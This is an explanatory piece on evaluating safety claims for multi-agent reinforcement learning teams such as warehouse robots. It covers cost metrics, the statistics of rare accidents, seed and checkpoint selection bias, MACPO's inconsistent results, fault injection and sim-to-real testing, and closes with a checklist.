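A team that never moves has a cost of zero, so a ranking by cost alone can place methods that fail at the task above ones that make progress. In one of Ji and colleagues' single-agent tasks, a four-legged robot must walk to a series of goals. Two methods had zero cost and zero reward. A third earned 30% of the unconstrained reward at half the permitted cost, but it would rank below both.

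Such a team has a low safe success rate, but the rate can be low because the team is dangerous or because it is idle. Reporting all four combinations of finishing and safety helps distinguish these cases. The table shows these combinations, calculated from the navigation results in *SafeDiSTL*. The "equal shares" row is for the version with a cost at every step.

| Method | Finished, safe | Finished, unsafe | Unfinished, safe | Unfinished, unsafe |
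|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1% | 50% | 0% | 49% |
| MACPO | 4% | 7% | 27% | 61% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 20% | 24% | 23% |
| Equal shares | 12% | 1% | 78% | 9% |
| SafeDiSTL | 44% | 28% | 11% | 17% |

Equal shares satisfied the constraint in 90% of episodes, far more than any other method, but its agents usually did not reach the goal. Over the last 20 steps, they averaged 5.3 metres from the goal, compared with 1.8 metres for SafeDiSTL. MACPO also rarely succeeded, and most of its episodes were unsafe.

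The paper also reports a "safe return", which sets the return of every unsafe episode to zero. MAPPO has the highest ordinary return of the five methods, 130, and the lowest safe return, 1.5.

A cost can also miss harm that moves elsewhere. In the traffic task, MACPO never overloaded the central region, but vehicles spent 5% more time in the network as a whole than under MAPPO, because traffic kept out of the centre waited in the outer regions.

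### Worst episodes, training and seeds

The worst episodes are hard to measure when accidents are rare, because the worst 1% of 500 test episodes is only five episodes. Yield's true mean cost over its worst 1% is 0.5, but a 500-episode test can't produce that estimate. It will give 0 if no contact occurs, 1 if one does and 2 if two do. The logged clearances help because safe episodes have them too.

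Anyone who plans to continue training on real robots also needs to know how many violations occur during training. Du and colleagues plot the average cost per step for teams that are allowed one collision per agent in 100 steps. The cost stays around or below 0.01, and when it slightly exceeds that, later updates correct it. The plot shows when the cost fell, but it is hard to read from it the total number of collisions during training, which determines the repair bill.

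Costs can also swing during training. Ji and colleagues found that costs swung more around the limit with multipliers than with methods that constrain each update. The tester should therefore report the cost of several late checkpoints (saved copies of the policies).

Results from different random seeds need separate rows. If five of six trained warehouse teams always yield and one always races, their average chance of contact is about 1.8%, but none of them has that rate, and the warehouse will install only one team. SafeDiSTL's mean safe success rate with two obstacles was 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across six seeds, so the mean is a poor estimate of any one team's rate.

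### How many clean episodes are enough

If a team has a chance *p* of contact in each episode, and episodes are independent, its chance of completing *n* episodes without contact is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean episodes, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

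| Clean episodes | Upper limit on the contact rate | Chance that Yield would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

A test of 500 episodes without contact therefore shows only that the contact rate is below about 0.6%. Yield would pass this test 61% of the time, and its measured cost would then be zero, the same as for a team that cannot collide. For the warehouse's 1% limit on contact, 299 episodes without contact are enough, but a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. A team must be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. Even a team with a true contact rate of 0.01% would have only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without contact.

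The tester should choose the number of episodes in advance and count every contact. If a contact occurs, the tester must not discard the test and start again, since almost any team will eventually produce a long clean run. One contact raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 4,700 episodes.

Pooling episodes from teams trained with different seeds gives less assurance about each team than about their average. *SafeDiSTL* tested six teams for 500 episodes each in every transport condition, or 3,000 episodes per condition. If all 3,000 had been free of safety violations, the upper limit on the six teams' average violation rate would be 0.1%, but the limit for any one team would still be 0.6%. Repeating the same few starting positions would weaken the evidence further.

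Testers can save time by starting episodes in dangerous situations. Suppose the warehouse robots can touch only if they reach their entrances within a second of each other, which happens in 1% of episodes. An overall contact rate of 0.1% then means a rate of 10% in those episodes, and 29 of them without contact are enough to rule that out. The calculation fails if the robots can also touch in some other way, so testers still need to run ordinary episodes to look for contacts they didn't expect.

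### Choosing the best of many runs

Suppose a designer trains 20 teams, all with a true contact rate of 1%, and tests each for 100 episodes. About seven will have no contact during testing. If the designer picks one of those, they will report a contact rate of 0%, although the team is no safer than the other 19.

When the teams do differ, picking the one with the lowest measured cost usually finds a better team than picking at random. That measurement still underestimates the team's true cost on average, because the team was probably also lucky in the test episodes. Testing the chosen team again on new episodes and reporting only the second result corrects this. In the example, 500 new episodes would contain about five contacts.

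Choosing between checkpoints of a single run introduces the same bias. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested its teams every 10,000 training steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average return. The paper also gives the average over the last five tests, which avoids this bias.

Selecting the checkpoint with the highest return is particularly risky when a multiplier makes the team alternate between Race and Yield. That checkpoint will be one that races, even if the team yielded in most of its recent updates.

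### Why MACPO's results disagree

MACPO, the algorithm designed to keep every update within budget, did well in the original paper's experiments but much worse in later experiments by other researchers.

| Source | Task | Result for MACPO |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, 2021 | Mostly parts of one robot | Cost at or near zero |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Parts of one robot, with a speed limit | Over budget on four of seven tasks, by 3% to 30% |
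| Du and colleagues, 2025 | Three to nine separate agents | Over budget at every team size |
| *SafeDiSTL*, 2026 | Three robots pushing a load past one obstacle | No deliveries, constraint broken in 91% of episodes |
| *SafeDiSTL*, 2026 | Six regions sharing a traffic centre | Constraint never broken, 48% of MAPPO's trips |

The tasks explain some of this. An ant in a corridor can often run forward and stay clear of the walls at the same time. In the transport task, obstacles block the direct route, so the robots must give up progress and coordinate a detour. But the task doesn't explain everything, because MAPPO-Lagrangian delivered the load past one obstacle in a third of episodes.

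Tuning also affects the results. When Du and colleagues trained MACPO with three agents, using one policy network for all of them instead of a separate network for each raised the success rate from 10% to 87% and hardly changed the cost. The separate networks in *SafeDiSTL*'s tests may therefore have hurt MACPO, though MAPPO-Lagrangian had them too.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments with three algorithms. They varied 15 hyperparameters, the settings that a designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. In nine of 18 tasks, these settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

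Implementations of the same algorithm can behave differently. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian, a single-agent method, on the humanoid speed task. The first had a cost of 2.38 times the limit and earned 72% of the unconstrained reward. The second had a cost of 0.79 times the limit and earned 71%. The third had a cost of only 0.01 times the limit, but it had barely learned the task and earned 5%.

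The form of the cost also makes a large difference. With equal shares in *SafeDiSTL*'s navigation task, switching from the peak cost to a cost at every step raised constraint satisfaction from 3% to 90%. In traffic, the same change reduced completed trips from 79% to 39% of MAPPO's. MACPO received the step cost, but again so did MAPPO-Lagrangian.

MACPO's update rule or its settings are therefore the most likely cause of its failure in the transport task. If the team never got within budget, it may have spent most of its training on recovery steps, which do not use the reward, and so learned little about delivering the load. Counting those steps would test this explanation.

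MACPO's 2021 results are therefore good evidence of how it performs on those tasks with that code and those settings, but only weak evidence of how it would perform in a warehouse. A designer considering MACPO should test it on the warehouse task and tune the alternatives just as carefully.

### More robots and unfamiliar partners

Trained teams often operate with more agents than they had in training, but tests of these larger teams may not include crowding. Du and colleagues enlarged their square world as they added agents. In their main comparison, its sides were 4√(*n*/3) for *n* agents, so the area per agent was the same for three agents as for nine. A warehouse that adds robots without adding floor space becomes more crowded, so its designer should also test more robots in the same area.

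Robots from safe teams can still be dangerous when paired with unfamiliar partners. Suppose two teams train separately for the passage. In one, robot A learns to go first, and in the other, robot B does. Both teams are safe, but if the warehouse combines A from the first team with B from the second, both robots will drive in.

With ten trained teams, the tester can pair every A with every B, which gives the ten original pairs and 90 new ones. Testing the new pairs shows whether each robot responds to what its partner does or relies on a habit it learned with its original partner. This matters whenever a warehouse replaces one robot or updates one robot's software before the others'.

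### A teammate that fails

Mguni and colleagues train teams to cope with faults. During training, a component called the Switcher chooses which agent fails and when. That agent then acts at random or follows a policy designed to do as much damage as possible. Each fault carries a penalty for the Switcher, so it learns to trigger faults when they do the most harm. At a simulated road junction, it concentrated them at the crossings and the points where cars enter and leave.

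The table compares teams trained with and without this method, all tested with faults. All use VDN, a standard algorithm that sums the agents' individual value estimates. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Task | Agents | Chance of a fault per step | Return without the method | Return with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road junction | 4 | 10% | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
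| Collecting food | 4 | 40% | 0.94 ± 0.002 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| StarCraft battle | 3 | 40% | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |
| StarCraft battle | 8 | 20% | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 |

With the method, the return in the smaller battle more than doubled, but returns without it varied so much between seeds that the size of the gain is very uncertain. Mguni and colleagues suggest that a fault does more damage in a small team, where no other agent can take over. The smaller team also had twice the fault rate, so comparing it with the team of eight cannot separate the effect of team size from that of the fault rate.

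At the junction, the method also reduced the share of episodes with any collision. It did about as well as EIR, another method for training robust teams, when the same agent always failed, and better than EIR when any agent could fail. A test in which the same agent always fails is therefore too easy.

These teams maximised reward without a separate cost constraint, so their results do not show whether a constrained team stays within budget after a fault. *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (2025) comes closer by treating the loss of an agent as a safety constraint, and reports results comparable to leading methods in StarCraft and simulated driving.

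The faults in Mguni and colleagues' tests also occur step by step, whereas a warehouse robot with a dead motor stays where it is. The tester should stop one robot inside the passage for the rest of the episode and check whether the other hits it. The delivery will fail, so the tester should report only contact, not the safe success rate.

### Noisy sensors and bad starting positions

Li and colleagues tested 13 kinds of disturbance, including noise in observations, wrong actions and changes in physical properties such as mass. Some disturbances affected every agent slightly, and others affected one agent more strongly. Teams that could handle one kind of disturbance often failed under another. For example, a team that tolerated small errors in every agent's actions could fail when a single agent had a noisy sensor.

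Teams that performed better under normal conditions also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Better hyperparameters raised performance under disturbance by 35% on average. Sharing one policy network tended to reduce robustness, although it had helped MACPO in Du and colleagues' tests. A setting that improves normal performance may therefore need another test with noise.

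Li and colleagues distinguish robustness, which is performance while a disturbance continues, from resilience, which is recovery after it ends. Some teams in their study showed only one of the two. In the warehouse, the tester can measure robustness by adding noise to the distance sensors throughout an episode, and resilience by starting an episode with both robots stationary and facing each other inside the passage.

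The study measured reward, which is a poor substitute for safety cost. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that errors in some agents' observations can greatly increase safety costs while barely changing the task reward. A tester who tracks only deliveries could miss the increase.

### From the simulator to real robots

Real robots have delays, worn wheels and sensors that fail in ways nobody programmed into the simulator. The original MACPO experiments and those in *SafeDiSTL* took place only in simulation, and Ji and colleagues warn that results from their suite may not carry over to complex real applications.

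Du and colleagues ran two demonstrations on small wheeled vehicles, one with three vehicles and one with six. No vehicle hit another or an obstacle. However, a motion-capture system supplied the true positions, so the demonstrations hardly test how the policy copes with real sensors. The policy's actions drove an idealised model of each vehicle, and a separate controller made the real vehicle follow the model's path. The demonstrations show that the vehicles can follow such paths accurately.

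Two clean runs also leave a collision rate of up to 78% plausible. Even the 16 clean flights per task with Def-MARL's drones leave an upper limit of 17%. A better test is practical for the warehouse, where an episode lasts ten seconds at 0.1 seconds per step. Running 299 episodes would take about 50 minutes, plus the time to return the robots to their starting positions. Testing for a limit of 0.1% would take more than eight hours of driving.

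### A checklist for safety claims

- **Definition:** Which harm does the cost measure, and what limit did the team have to meet?
- **Task:** Do return, cost and safe success come from the same episodes, and how often did the team simply fail to finish?
- **Rare events:** How many independent episodes did the tester run, and what upper limit on the accident rate follows?
- **Severity:** How bad were the worst episodes, and how small was the clearance in the others?
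- **Training:** How many violations occurred before the team became safe?
- **Seeds:** Does the report give each trained team's result separately?
- **Selection:** Did the tester use new episodes after choosing the team?
- **Comparison:** Did the other methods have the same cost, similar networks and equally careful tuning?
- **Shield:** Was a shield active during the test, and will the same shield run afterwards?
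- **Changed conditions:** What happened to the cost with more crowding, new partners, a failed robot and noisy sensors?
- **Hardware:** How many runs used real robots, and did the policy rely on the sensors it will have at work?
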